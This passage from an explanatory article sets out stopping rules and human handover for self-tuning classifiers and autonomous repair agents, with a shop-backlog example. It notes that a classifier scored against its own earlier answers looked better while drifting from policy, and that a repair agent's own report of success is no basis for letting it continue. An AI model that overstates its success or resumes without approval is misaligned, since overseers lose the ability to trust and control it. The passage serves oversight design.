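- *Pausing*, when quality becomes a concern
- *Diagnosing*, when there seems to be a fundamental problem

The controller can return from Pausing if quality recovers. But if a systemic fault repeats, the loop halts in Diagnosing and hands over to a person. A separate detector ends runs that alternate between two prompts without improving, which saves thousands of classifications per run.

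Meta also keeps evaluation separate from the model being evaluated. In one case, tuning seemed to improve the classifier when the team scored it against the same model's earlier answers, but human-reviewed labels showed that it was drifting away from the intended policy. By the same logic, operators shouldn't use a repair agent's own report of success to decide whether the agent may continue.

The shop could adapt both of Meta's rules. One would stop the loop if a fault returns after two repairs of the same kind, which would end the hourly restarts after two hours. The other would stop it when the agent goes back to an earlier repair within five steps. In the backlog example, this would have stopped the agent at step 2, before the backlog grew from 525 requests to 2,356 over the next two steps.

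When a repair agent halts, however, the fault remains, whereas Meta's existing classifier can keep working after its tuning stops. The stopping rule for a repair loop therefore has to block the agent, start the fallback controller and call an engineer at the same moment.

The agent also shouldn't resume on its own when the measurements improve, because the fallback may be the only reason they improved. Zhao and colleagues recommend returning the agent to shadow mode when unsupported actions increase or the available measurements change, and keeping it there until new replays and canary tests justify restoring write access. A new version of the language model should go through the same process, since the 300 clean runs tested only the old version.
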